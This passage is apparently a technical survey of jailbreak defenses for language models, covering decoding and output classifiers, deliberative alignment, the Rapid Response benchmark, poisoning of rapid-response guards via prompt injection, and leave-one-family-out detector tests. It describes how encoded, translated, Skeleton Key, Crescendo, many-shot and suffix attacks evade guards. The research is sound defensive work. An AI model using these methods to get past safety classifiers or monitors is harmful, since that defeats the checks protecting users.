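The rewriting defense cut attack success by 86% and raised the false positive rate by only four percentage points. NeMo Guardrails stopped about as many attacks but blocked far more harmless requests. The test used 90 harmless instructions, each in two forms, so a four-point increase is only about seven inputs.

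This test used only the two image-based attacks that had worked best on GPT-4o. It included no text ciphers, translations or multi-turn conversations, so the result doesn't establish how well the defense generalizes across the class that the same paper defines.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea much more broadly in *Blind, Not Weak*. Their defense transcribes any text in an image, restates the request in plain language and passes the result to a safety classifier. They tried it with five classifiers and two small models that accept images, against five text encodings and six ways of putting a request in an image.

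They also changed how success is counted. Instead of averaging the judge's scores s(a, P) over every attack a and request P, Zhang and colleagues take the highest score that any of the 11 attacks gets on each request and then average over requests:

success rate = average over P of max over a of s(a, P).

A request counts as broken if any of the attacks works on it, which is the relevant measure when an attacker can try them all. The success rates in the table are for the strongest classifier, and the false positive rates are ranges across all five classifiers. False positives include refusals by the model itself.

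| Defense | Success, Qwen2.5-VL | Success, InternVL3 | False positives, Qwen2.5-VL | False positives, InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 94% | 26% | 60% |
| Classifier alone | 66% | 82% | 29–65% | 59–82% |
| Classifier with decoding | 68% | 70% | 33–62% | 63–84% |

Decoding sharply reduced the success of eight or nine of the 11 attacks when each was considered separately. But against an attacker who could choose among them, it made no useful difference on Qwen2.5-VL, and the apparent improvement on InternVL3 was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The attacker mostly succeeded instead with the encodings that decoding handled badly.

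The false positive rates look high partly because the benchmark consists of harmless requests that are hard to tell from harmful ones. Ordinary users would probably get fewer refusals.

The block rates help explain the failures. Four of the five classifiers could read only text, so they blocked none of the requests hidden in images. Transcribing the images raised their block rates to between 67% and 90%, but it also led to more harmless images being blocked, by widely varying amounts. One classifier's block rate rose by about 70 percentage points on attacks and 9 on harmless images, while another's rose by 84 and 69.

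The classifiers blocked 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 43.4% of the same requests written as computer code, even though they could read every character. They blocked even fewer of the decoded versions, only 18–27%. A model can lose information when it reverses a transformation, even one that is reversible in principle.

Zhang and colleagues then had the classifier check the text both before and after decoding. This lowered the attack success rate to 43–69%, but the false positive rate reached 83–91% for most classifiers. No combination of classifier and decoding step they tested had both an attack success rate of 40% or lower and a false positive rate under 70%. This limit applies only to the systems they tested, so better classifiers and decoders could change it.

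### Checking the answer instead

If the model's answer is in plain language, a developer can check it without knowing how the attacker disguised the request, and so doesn't have to anticipate the enormous number of possible input encodings. Deployed systems already use output classifiers for this.

Attackers can respond by having the model encode its answer too, so that the attack uses one transformation for the request and another for the answer. An output classifier that reads only plain language covers every attack with a plain answer, but it may miss those with an encoded answer. Such attacks are common; of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, 19 use ciphers to disguise both the request and the answer. In the Base64 experiments of Wei and colleagues, encoding both worked much better than encoding the request alone.

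Encoding the answer makes the attacker's job harder, because the model has to write at length in the cipher without losing the content. A weak model might fail at this, but a more capable one might manage it easily. The developer can either decode answers before checking them, which raises the same difficulties as decoding requests, or block answers that the classifier can't read. Programmers have ordinary reasons to ask for Base64 or compressed data, so blocking all such answers would raise the false positive rate.

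Less common languages can serve the same purpose. When Broomfield and colleagues asked for answers in Welsh, single-message attacks succeeded 84% of the time on Claude 3 Sonnet and 11% on Claude 3 Opus. An output classifier trained mainly on English might miss these answers, while one that reads Welsh well would have a chance to block them.

### Training models to reason about policy

A model that understands an encoded request could also judge it, which would remove the need for a separate decoder. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how to train models to do this. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers) to be helpful, without any safety data. It then puts the relevant safety policy in the prompt, collects answers whose reasoning refers to the policy, and removes the policy from the prompt. Training on these examples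 teaches the model both the policy and how to apply it. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that are judged to be good by a second model that can see the policy.

In an example from OpenAI, the o1 model receives a request in ROT13, a well-known letter substitution, with instructions not to print the decoded text. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, compares it with the policy and refuses. This comes close to the safety-capability parity that Wei and colleagues recommended.

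OpenAI tested transfer by leaving encoded and non-English requests out of the safety training and then checking how the model handled them. It reports strong generalization to unfamiliar safety scenarios. The model had presumably seen common encodings and many languages during pretraining, so this tests for mismatched generalization. It is a weaker test of how the model handles ciphers that an attacker invents and teaches it later.

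The blogger thezvi also pointed out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that OpenAI's evaluations used jailbreaks designed against models without this training. Attackers will probably look for ways to mislead the reasoning.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, provide a more direct comparison. They trained two versions of the same base model on the same 5,000 harmful requests, plus harmless ones. One version learned to refuse immediately, and the other learned to reason about safety first. Neither trained on the disguised attacks used for testing. The success rates for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, as scored by an automated classifier, come from *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*:

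| Attack | 8B, refusal | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusal | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreak prompts from the internet | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| SelfCipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Requests in the past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

Plain harmful requests almost never succeeded after either kind of training, but only the reasoning training transferred well to the held-out attacks. More refusal examples weren't a reliable substitute. When the researchers increased the harmful requests from 800 to 5,000 and added many more harmless ones, SelfCipher's success rate against the smaller refusal-trained model rose from 50% to 58%.

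SelfCipher uses role-play and examples in ordinary language, not encoded text, so the excellent result in its row doesn't show that the defense works on encodings. The past-tense row is closer to a true rewriting, and attack success there was 66% and 53% lower for the reasoning models than with refusal training. That is a substantial improvement but far from covering the class. The comparison also doesn't hold the false positive rate equal. The researchers measured coding, math and tool use to check that the models remained helpful, but a model could do well on all three while refusing more harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

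When Wang and colleagues sampled many answers to the same attack, at least one was often safe. They argue that the refusal-trained models already had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it consistently. The result supports training models to use this knowledge more reliably, although a user normally receives only one answer, and the attack succeeds if that answer is harmful.

Later evidence is mixed. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that models trained on the reasoning of stronger models still kept some unsafe behavior, which it attributes to the base model. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* suggests that safety reasoning learned only in English may carry over less well when a model reasons in the language of the prompt. In a small experiment, training on translated reasoning worked better than training on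 English reasoning alone. For current models, the strongest evidence against full transfer is Rivasseau's 2026 attacks, which succeeded against models including one from OpenAI. OpenAI likely still trains its models to reason about policy, and if so, that training has not stopped every attack in this class.

### When encodings form one class

Whether all encodings form one class depends on the defense. Rapid Response, a benchmark that tests how well defenses generalize from a few examples, treats ciphers as one attack strategy. This grouping is reasonable for a defense that recovers the original request or evaluates its meaning. It does not suit a filter that detects Base64 characters, because that filter would miss a request translated into Welsh.

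Letter substitutions are probably the best candidate for a single class. A developer can train on some randomly chosen substitutions and test on others, and with 26! available, there will always be some that can't have been in the training data. If the attack success rate falls equally for both groups at the same false positive rate, the fix has generalized across the substitutions the developer sampled from. The developer should then test the simplest and the most complex substitutions separately, because an attacker will choose whichever works best.

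Attacks that change a request's language seem to divide into smaller classes. *Minionese*, a benchmark covering 18 languages, compares ordinary translation, mixing languages, writing a language in another script, and the unnatural phrasing typical of translated text. Each produced a different pattern of vulnerability. For text in another script, the pattern depended on the script, while mixing languages remained effective even for the languages with the least training data. A fix tested only on ordinary translation could therefore miss the other three, even though all four preserve roughly the same meaning.

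The 11 attacks in Zhang and colleagues' study also differ in which requests they break, though they partly overlap. With the strongest classifier on Qwen2.5-VL and no decoding, the average attack succeeded about 17% of the time, and at least one attack succeeded on 66% of requests. That second figure would have been at least 87% if the attacks had succeeded independently, and no higher than the best single attack's rate if they had all broken the same requests. After decoding, code was the only attack that succeeded on 18–27% of requests, and a method that scatters the request across an image was the only one that succeeded on another 6–13%. Each of the other attacks was the only one to succeed on at most 6%.

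For this defense, it is most useful to group attacks by what prevents the classifier from judging the request. Plain text in an image needs to be transcribed. Text scattered across an image also needs a check of the full transcript, because a short restatement can miss parts of it. Code needs a classifier that can recognize harmful requests in code, because decoding doesn't add that ability. A developer can test each group separately and should repeat the tests when upgrading the protected model.

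## Blocking a whole strategy after one example: the Rapid Response benchmark

A developer who discovers a new jailbreak may have only one example of it and little time to decide where it fits in a taxonomy. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether one example is enough to block similar attacks. For each of six published attack strategies, they showed a defense one successful attack and had a language model write many more like it for the defense to learn from. They then measured how well the defense stopped other attacks using the same strategy.

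The Rapid Response paper presents its approach as an alternative to building a defense that resists every jailbreak, noting that people had publicly broken many defenses within hours of release. Some attacks get through, and the developer tries to find them and quickly block similar ones. To do this, the developer must be able to recognize a harmful answer after the model has sent it, even if not in time to stop it. The approach works best when the first few failures do little damage, so it is a poor fit for cases in which a single answer could cause a disaster.

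### How the benchmark works

Each strategy has an original form, which the defense learns from, and a variant that it doesn't see until the test.

| Strategy | Original form | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A helper model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies | Also translates words, misspells sensitive ones and inserts random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Places the request inside a table or program to be completed | Places it inside a paragraph to be completed |
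| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also dictates an agreeable opening |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Moves toward the harmful request over several messages | Also encodes all the user's messages |
| Cipher | Uses a Caesar cipher or numerical character codes | Uses Morse code |

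The protected models were GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. A safety classifier called Llama Guard 2 checked each input before the model received it. The training attacks, the tests of the original forms and the tests of the variants each used a separate set of 100 harmful requests, so a defense couldn't do well by memorizing requests. An automated judge based on Llama 3 decided which attacks had succeeded.

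Peng and colleagues call the step that writes new attacks "jailbreak proliferation". They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one observed attack and a different harmful request. The model summarized the strategy and then wrote an attack that applied it to the new request. In the notation used earlier, the developer has observed τ(P) and asks for τ(P′) for many other requests P′. The researchers generated 1,000 attacks per strategy this way and gave them to five defenses:

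- **Guard fine-tuning** trains the input classifier on the observed attacks, the generated ones and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- **Pattern-matching rules** block any prompt containing certain arrangements of characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rules and revised them if they missed the attack or matched a known harmless prompt.
- **An embedding classifier** learns to recognize attacks from the output of an embedding model.
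- **A few-shot guard** shows the input classifier the five known attacks most similar to the new prompt.
- **A defense prompt** adds a reminder to the user's message, written to make the model refuse the attack but still answer harmless requests.

### Results with one example per strategy

Fine-tuning the guard worked best. Averaged across models, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the original forms and by 93.6% on the unseen variants. The fix transferred to the variants, but about one in 16 of the variants that had previously succeeded still did, compared with one in 250 of the original attacks.

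The pattern-matching rules also cut success on the original forms more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants. This makes sense because a rule matches particular characters, and several of the variants change the characters while keeping the strategy. The embedding classifier also lost a lot on the variants, while the few-shot guard held up better. Testing only the original forms would have made the rules seem much closer to fine-tuning in effectiveness than they were.

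Training on the generated attacks made the guard much more effective. Peng and colleagues also trained it on only the one observed attack per strategy, repeated until the training set was the same size. Attacks then succeeded 12% of the time on average across the original forms and variants, compared with about 1.3% with all the generated attacks. If the two test sets had similar success rates before the fix, these figures imply a starting rate of very roughly 38%. Repeating a single example per strategy would then have cut success by about two-thirds, and the generated attacks would have removed most of the rest.

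Other defenses gained less from the generated attacks. Attack success roughly halved for the pattern-matching rules and the embedding classifier. Without generated attacks, the defense prompt worked better than both the rules and fine-tuning, but adding them barely improved it.

Fine-tuning also worked better when a more capable model wrote the attacks. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest cut the remaining attack success by about 40%, although the improvement wasn't steady from one model to the next.

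### What the false positive test covers

Peng and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT queries, after filtering out inappropriate content. After fine-tuning the guard, they adjusted its blocking threshold until the whole system refused the same share of harmless training prompts as before. Refusals of the harmless test prompts rose only slightly, so the large drop in attack success can't be explained by the guard blocking more prompts of every kind.

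The researchers applied this adjustment only to the fine-tuned guard, so the comparison doesn't hold the false positive rate equal across the five defenses. This doesn't undermine the main conclusion, because fine-tuning had both the lowest attack success and the smallest effect on refusals.

A more serious limitation is the choice of harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues point out that the guard was trained on WildChat prompts, so it may have adapted to that collection. WildChat probably contains very few harmless messages in Morse code or harmless requests that look like Skeleton Key. A guard that learned to block all Morse code would stop every Morse code attack and have almost no measured false positives. Including harmless requests in the same formats as the attacks would have tested for this.

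### How different the variants are

The 93.6% figure is an average over the six strategies, so it could hide a large failure on one of them. If all six variants had equal success rates before the fix, the remaining 6.4% could be spread evenly, or the fix could have stopped five variants completely while the sixth kept 38% of its original success. The difference would matter a lot to a developer, and the pairs differ enough that an uneven result is plausible.

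The many-shot variant changes the least, since it only adds more examples. Llama Guard 2 accepts at most 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the researchers cut the middle out of longer prompts. Once an attack is over that limit, adding examples may hardly change the guard's input.

The guard originally blocked every many-shot attack, so the researchers added notes telling it that the messages were safe. A fine-tuned guard could learn to treat those notes as a sign of an attack, which is another reason to expect transfer, since the longer variant presumably contains them too. GPT-4o resisted the many-shot strategy even with the notes, so the researchers left that combination out.

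In ReNeLLM's variant, the guard learns from requests hidden in tables and computer programs and then has to recognize them in ordinary paragraphs. This is a reasonable test of whether it has learned the strategy, because the paragraphs still contain the unfinished task but lack the symbols typical of code.

The Skeleton Key variant keeps the original attack and adds prefix injection. Both parts are competing-objectives attacks in the scheme of Wei and colleagues, but the guard could block the variant by recognizing the original attack alone, without detecting what the two parts have in common.

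The Cipher pair comes closest to testing the class of encodings discussed in the previous section. A guard that has learned from two encodings has to stop a third, Morse code, which looks quite different from either. This is a useful test of transfer, but Morse code is one well-known code in a class that includes more than 10²⁶ letter substitutions alone. Blocking it also wouldn't show that the guard could decode it, for the reason given above.

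The other two variants add transformations that their original strategies don't use. PAIR normally produces readable prose, and its variant adds misspellings, random characters and translated words. ReNeLLM already uses all three. Because the guard trains on all six strategies together, it may have learned about these changes from the ReNeLLM examples, which would make the PAIR variant a new combination of familiar parts.

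The Crescendo variant raises the same problem more sharply. The original attack is recognizable by its gradual escalation over several messages. The variant encodes the user's messages in Base64 or leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols. A developer grouping attacks by transformation would put this variant with the encoding attacks, not with Crescendo. If the fix stops the variant, the Cipher examples might be the reason, even though they use different encodings. A developer could check by retraining the guard without them.

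The benchmark's classes therefore don't follow a single principle. Cipher is a transformation, Skeleton Key is closer to a failure mechanism, and PAIR is a search procedure that generates prompts that may have little in common. Each class is a published attack method plus one modification that Peng and colleagues chose. They meant the modifications to simulate attackers adapting to a new defense, but fixed them in advance. A real attacker could try several and keep whichever worked best against the updated guard.

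The main results also lack a comparison with attacks outside the class. All six strategies contribute training examples, so the test shows only that a fix works on variants of known strategies. Measuring how well it would handle a seventh strategy would require a test that leaves out a whole family.

### A class defined by a generator

Another way to define "similar" is jailbreak proliferation, where the class is whatever a language model writes when asked to imitate the observed attack. The developer doesn't have to name the strategy or choose a taxonomy. Peng and colleagues gave the generator only one attack at a time because they assumed the developer couldn't tell which attacks belonged together.

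This is convenient, but it makes the class depend on how well the generator understands the attack. The researchers report many unfaithful copies. In one Cipher example, the assigned request was about breaking into a secure network. The generated text used character codes correctly but decoded to a muddled question about making access secure. A Skeleton Key example that was supposed to ask for a bomb instead asked for a device to warn the community in an emergency. Even one of the examples presented as faithful copied ReNeLLM's code format but dealt with self-harm instead of the assigned topic, identity theft.

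Such copies are still labeled "jailbreak" during training, so the guard learns from some of them to treat a harmless request as an attack if it has a certain form. That could help it block the whole strategy, which may partly explain why the fix worked despite the mistakes. It could also cause false positives on harmless requests in the same form, and WildChat is unlikely to reveal them.

The generator also mostly changes the request P and keeps the transformation τ fixed, while the unseen variants change τ. To cover them, a developer could ask for attacks that alter the strategy too, but giving the generator more freedom makes it harder to define the class the fix is meant to cover.

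### Adapting without a full retraining

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, used two of the benchmark's strategies to test a fix that requires no retraining. They kept a store of 50,000 plain harmful requests, each with a refusal, and added 100 examples of each new attack when it appeared. For every user message, the system retrieved a few of the most similar entries and showed them to the model before it answered. The class is the set of prompts for which the system finds the right examples. For ReNeLLM and Skeleton Key, the system found them almost every time with only 8 to 16 stored examples of the attack.

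Their experiments include a comparison that Peng and colleagues' main results lack, since they tried examples of one strategy against another. These are average success rates for Skeleton Key on three small models:

| Examples shown to the model | Skeleton Key success |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| A standard fixed set of refusals | 41% |
| Refusals of ReNeLLM attacks | 43% |
| Retrieved examples, with Skeleton Key in the store | 20% |

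The ReNeLLM examples helped no more than the standard ones, so for this type of defense it seems right to treat the two strategies as separate classes. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the last row also uses retrieval. A fine-tuned guard might transfer more from one strategy to the other.

Defending against an attack doesn't always require examples of that attack. With the store of plain requests, the success rate fell from 34.9% to 2.5% for strings found by automated search, but only from 33.3% to 15.9% for PAIR. Chen and colleagues checked that the models remained good at coding, math and general knowledge. They didn't report how often the models refused harmless requests, though showing a model several refusals before each answer is more likely to increase those refusals than to weaken the abilities they tested.

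Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate the discovery of new attacks as well. Their guard is a small classifier that compares the activations from each prompt with those from its ordinary training prompts. If f(x) is the average activation for prompt x, μ_c the average for class c (safe or unsafe) and Σ a matrix describing how the activations normally vary together, the distance is

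d(x) = min over c of √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)].

A prompt counts as new if d(x) is above a threshold, such as the value that 99% of the training prompts fall below. The guard then trains on that prompt.

The researchers trained the guard on ten types of attack, one prompt at a time, and tested it on 50 held-out prompts of the same type. The guard reached its best performance after a median of two updates. Attacks built on a fixed template, such as a persona, took about two updates, while Base64 and translation into Zulu took noticeably more. When the researchers stopped training as soon as the guard detected 95% of an attack type, it detected 86% of held-out Base64 attacks, 92% of the Zulu ones, and 100% of the other eight types.

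Needing only two updates is impressive, but this test is easier than the Rapid Response variants. All the held-out prompts were harmful and had the same format as the training prompts, so a guard could score 100% by blocking everything in Base64. The harmless prompts that Yang and colleagues used to check for damage were in ordinary language. Distance from the training prompts measures how unusual a message is, not how harmful, so in real traffic the detector would also flag unusual harmless messages. Someone would have to keep the guard from learning to block them.

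Some newer systems try to separate these cases. The guardrail in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) monitors live traffic for two kinds of failure: a jailbreak with a new form (a new τ) and a harmful category with new content (a new P). It updates only after confirming a failure. The distinction is useful because defending against a new disguise requires examples across many harms, while a new harm requires examples of that harm in many disguises.

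Another approach defines an attack class by what the attacks do. According to *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026), a monitor that Piet and colleagues proposed in 2025 recognizes jailbreaks by whether they make the model answer known harmful prompts. The monitor can therefore recognize an attack that doesn't resemble anything in its training data, but it would probably miss a jailbreak that works on only one unusual request.

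### Attackers who respond to the updates

The few-example tests above don't let the attacker study the updated defense and try again. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) does use an adaptive attacker, a second language model that reads each reply and revises its next prompt.

*DARWIN* (2026) builds such an attacker into the training. The attacking system keeps evolving, and the guard trains continuously on the attacks it produces, so the generated class can grow beyond imitations of a single observed attack. The guard detected an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks, more than any of the other guards tested. But this detection rate doesn't show how the guard would do against a different adaptive attacker, and it doesn't measure false positives.

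Rapid response also gives attackers a new target, because the developer trains the guard on material derived from their attacks. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks to exploit it. *Rapid Poison* demonstrated this using prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions contained in text submitted as data. The attacker's instructions reach the model that writes the new attacks and influence what it adds to the guard's training set.

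The researchers used this to cause two opposite failures. In one, the guard learned to block harmless prompts that had a feature the attacker chose, such as a subject or a formatting style. In the other, it learned to let jailbreaks through if they contained a particular concept. The attacker could alter only examples labeled as jailbreaks, so it caused the second failure by keeping the concept out of those examples, which led the guard to associate the concept with safe prompts.

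Both attacks flipped nearly all the targeted decisions with 1% of the data poisoned. In a training set like that of Peng and colleagues, which had about 6,000 attacks and as many harmless prompts for most models, that would be roughly 60 to 120 prompts, depending on whether the percentage counts one kind of prompt or both. According to *Rapid Poison*, production systems, including Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards (stricter protections for its more capable models), use the rapid response method. The hidden concept also let through jailbreaks from strategies that the guard had been specifically trained to block, so one poisoning could undo fixes for several attack classes at once.

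## Detectors tested on attack families left out of training

Rapid Response tests a defense on new variants of strategies it has already learned from. A stricter test removes a whole attack family from the training data and checks whether the defense still stops that family. Recent results from this leave-one-family-out test range from poor to near-perfect, and much of the difference comes from how researchers set up the test.

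### How the test works

With five attack families, the test has five rounds. In each round, the researcher:

1. removes every example of one family from the training data
2. trains the defense on the other four families and on harmless prompts
3. sets the blocking threshold, without using the removed family, so that the defense blocks a fixed share of harmless prompts, such as 1%
4. measures how often the defense detects the removed family and how often it blocks new harmless prompts

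The third step is easy to get wrong because the removed family is no longer held out if a researcher uses it to tune the threshold or to pick the best of several trained versions.

The held-out score also needs a comparison. Let d_out be the detection rate for a family when training leaves it out, and d_in the rate when training includes other examples of it. The gap is

g = d_in − d_out.

If both rates are high and the gap is small, the distinction between this family and the others doesn't affect the defense, and a developer can treat them as one class. If the gap is large, the distinction does matter for this defense, and a developer who encounters the family for the first time should expect to need examples of it. If both rates are low, the defense doesn't work on this family, and the result doesn't show whether the grouping is good.

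### The precedent in image recognition

Image recognition researchers encountered this problem first. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers to resist one or more kinds of distortion, then attacked them with other kinds, such as artificial fog and snow. The training gave little protection against distortions it hadn't included. They also found that the standard attacks, which limit the size of the pixel changes, gave highly correlated results, so a defense could pass several of these tests without being general.

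Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, defined the problem formally. For an image x, let S(x) be the altered versions that the defender trains against and T(x) a larger set that also contains unforeseen ones. A classifier first computes features h(x) and then makes a decision from them. The variation of the features over T is

V(h, T) = average over x of max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖.

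In words, it is how far apart an attacker can push the features of two versions of the same image. Let L(S) and L(T) be the classifier's average loss under the worst attack in each set, and suppose the loss changes by at most c per unit of change in the features. Then

L(T) − L(S) ≤ c · V(h, T).

This holds because the worst known attack and the worst unforeseen attack both lie in T(x), so their features can't be further apart than the maximum.

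The defender can't calculate V(h, T) without knowing T. The condition for robustness to carry over is therefore that some increasing function s, which approaches 0 as its input does, satisfies

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

for every h that training could produce. Put simply, anything that keeps the features steady under the known attacks must also keep them fairly steady under the unforeseen ones.

Jailbreaks have no agreed T, so nobody can compute the bound for them. The bound also limits only the gap between known and unforeseen attacks, and a useless classifier that ignores its input would have no gap. Still, the condition suggests checking whether a language-model defense relies on something that a new attack leaves unchanged.

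### Three defenses with very different scores

*AttentionSwitch*, the attention-head defense described earlier, lost almost no protection when its training left out jailbreaks. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) describes a detector for adversarial suffixes, strings that an automated search adds to the end of a request. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a model's system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions). The test works the same way for prompt leakage, although it isn't a form of jailbreaking.

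| Defense | Left out of training | What it judges | Held-out result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionSwitch | All jailbreaks | One prompt | 96.4% rejected |
| Entropy detector | One of five suffix families | One prompt | F1 score of 0.51 |
| AdvGuard | One of four leakage families | A group of linked queries | 99.98% detected |

These numbers aren't on a common scale, and each needs some unpacking.

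**AttentionSwitch.** The training set had only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, and the test covered nine kinds of attack on five models. The undefended models already rejected 71% of the attacks on average, so the defense had 29% left to stop, and it stopped about seven-eighths of that. The average also mostly measures one kind of attack, because six of the nine are strings found by automated search. Separating the attacks shows differences that the average hides. These are the shares of attacks that the models did not reject, averaged over the five models:

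| Harmful training examples | Plain requests | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG strings | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 9.6% | 42.8% | 30.5% | 51.1% |
| Plain requests only | 0.7% | 5.6% | 4.4% | 6.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 0.2% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| GCG strings only | 0.9% | 6.3% | 1.9% | 7.7% |

GCG is a well-known search method for such strings, and PAIR is the rewriting attack from Rapid Response. Training on human-written jailbreaks protected against GCG strings nearly as well as training on the strings themselves. But a defense trained on GCG strings let through about six times as many human-written jailbreaks as one trained on human-written jailbreaks. PAIR's prompts followed the same pattern as the human-written jailbreaks, which makes sense because both are readable prose. The attack family used for training therefore matters somewhat to this defense.

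The defense probably transfers well because it strengthens a behavior the model already has and doesn't need to recognize any particular disguise. Its training examples pair harmful requests with refusals that the undefended model already gives. This should work as long as the model can still tell that a request is harmful. Encoding attacks would be the obvious way to test that, but none of the nine attacks is of this kind.

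Ordinary safety fine-tuning on the same 30-prompt budget shows why the false positive rate matters. The fine-tuned models rejected 96.1% of the attacks, almost the same as with AttentionSwitch, but they had mostly learned to refuse and gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of ordinary harmless requests, compared with 97.7% under AttentionSwitch.

A held-out family is also easier to stop than an attacker who adapts to the defense. When the researchers ran GCG and PAIR directly against models defended with plain requests only, 14.8% of attacks got past the refusals, compared with about 5.3% for the fixed versions of the same two attacks.

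**The entropy detector.** As a language model reads a prompt, it predicts each next token, and the entropy H_t measures how uncertain that prediction is. Adversarial suffixes tend to raise this uncertainty and keep it high. The detector takes the typical level and spread of entropy from the system prompt, converts each H_t in the user's message into a standardized value Z_t, and keeps a running total:

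W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t − k).

A brief rise soon fades from the running total W_t, while a lasting one builds up until W_t crosses a threshold and triggers an alarm. The constant k controls how quickly W_t falls. Training sets only the threshold, so leaving out an attack family changes nothing else in the detector.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues score it with F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms:

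F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of attacks missed. In the detector's more sensitive setting, the average F1 was 0.85 with all families pooled and 0.51 with one held out. That looks like a failure to generalize. But another measure, AUROC, stayed at about 0.9. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so the detector ranked unfamiliar attacks above harmless prompts about as well as familiar ones.

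The proportions of the test set probably explain most of the fall. The pooled test has 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts, but each family has only 100 to 312 attacks, and each seems to have faced the full set of harmless prompts. Consider a detector that always catches 85% of attacks and always flags 20% of harmless prompts, which is close to how this one performs on the pooled data:

| Test set | Attacks | Harmless prompts | F1 |
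|---|---|---|---|
| All families pooled | 1,012 | 1,012 | 0.83 |
| Largest family | 312 | 1,012 | 0.68 |
| A family of 200 | 200 | 1,012 | 0.59 |
| Smallest family | 100 | 1,012 | 0.44 |

The detector's average F1 over the five families would be 0.58 even though it detects every family equally well. That accounts for roughly three-quarters of the reported drop. The rest may come from the threshold. Entropy rises quickly on GCG strings and more gradually on suffixes written to be fluent, so a threshold tuned on one kind can be wrong for the other.

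The test is also narrow. All five families add an optimized suffix to a request, so they would count as one class if attacks were grouped by transformation. Holding out persuasive rewrites with no suffix would be a much harder test.

**AdvGuard** is designed to detect attackers who ask for the system prompt many times in slightly different ways. It links each query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough, and identifies unusually large groups of linked queries. A neural network then classifies each group using only the strength and arrangement of the links, not the words in the queries.

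Nayan and colleagues held out each of four attack families in turn. AdvGuard detected 99.9% of one and 100% of the other three, with no false positives. The design gives AdvGuard two advantages over a detector that reads single prompts. First, it waits until a group has at least 30 queries, so it has far more evidence for each decision. Second, the families share the repetition that the network's features capture and differ mainly in wording, which the features leave out. Changing the family therefore barely changes the features, which is close to an ideal case of the condition from image recognition.

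Another of their experiments supports this explanation. In simulated conversations, the part of AdvGuard that reads one prompt at a time detected 69% of attacks. Adding the search for unusually large groups raised this to 100%, before the neural network ran. That search learns what is normal from harmless queries and needs no attack examples, so holding out an attack family can't hurt it much. The network then reduced false positives, from 6.7% to 3.2% on real ChatGPT conversations.

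AdvGuard's attack class is best described as repeated, similar queries in one session. It excludes attackers who succeed on the first try or spread their queries over several accounts.

### When a family has less variety than it seems

Attack families often come from public collections, and a collection can hold hundreds of prompts with very little variety. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case, a family called SAA whose prompts all made the same harmful request and differed mainly in the suffix. A detector that had learned to recognize that request could catch the entire family and appear to have generalized to a new kind of attack.

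They found this while retesting MTK, a detector built without any jailbreak examples, so every jailbreak family is held out. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced MTK in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. It compares a prompt's activations at each layer of the model with those of 800 harmless and 800 plainly harmful reference prompts, then flags unusual patterns.

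Tehabsim and colleagues checked for the problem by combining SAA's template and suffixes with 850 different requests. They set the threshold to flag about 5% of real users' harmless messages.

| Model | AUROC, one request | AUROC, 850 requests | Detected, one request | Detected, 850 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 11.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Mistral | 0.98 | 0.98 | 100% | 99.9% |
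| Vicuna | 0.85 | 0.75 | 2.6% | 1.8% |

The shared request inflated AUROC on two of the four models but barely changed the share of attacks detected. Measuring this confound required the second set, and a detector that relies more on a prompt's topic might have done much worse on that set. Removing the suffixes from the 850 prompts raised detection to 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, so the suffixes were hiding the attacks on those models.

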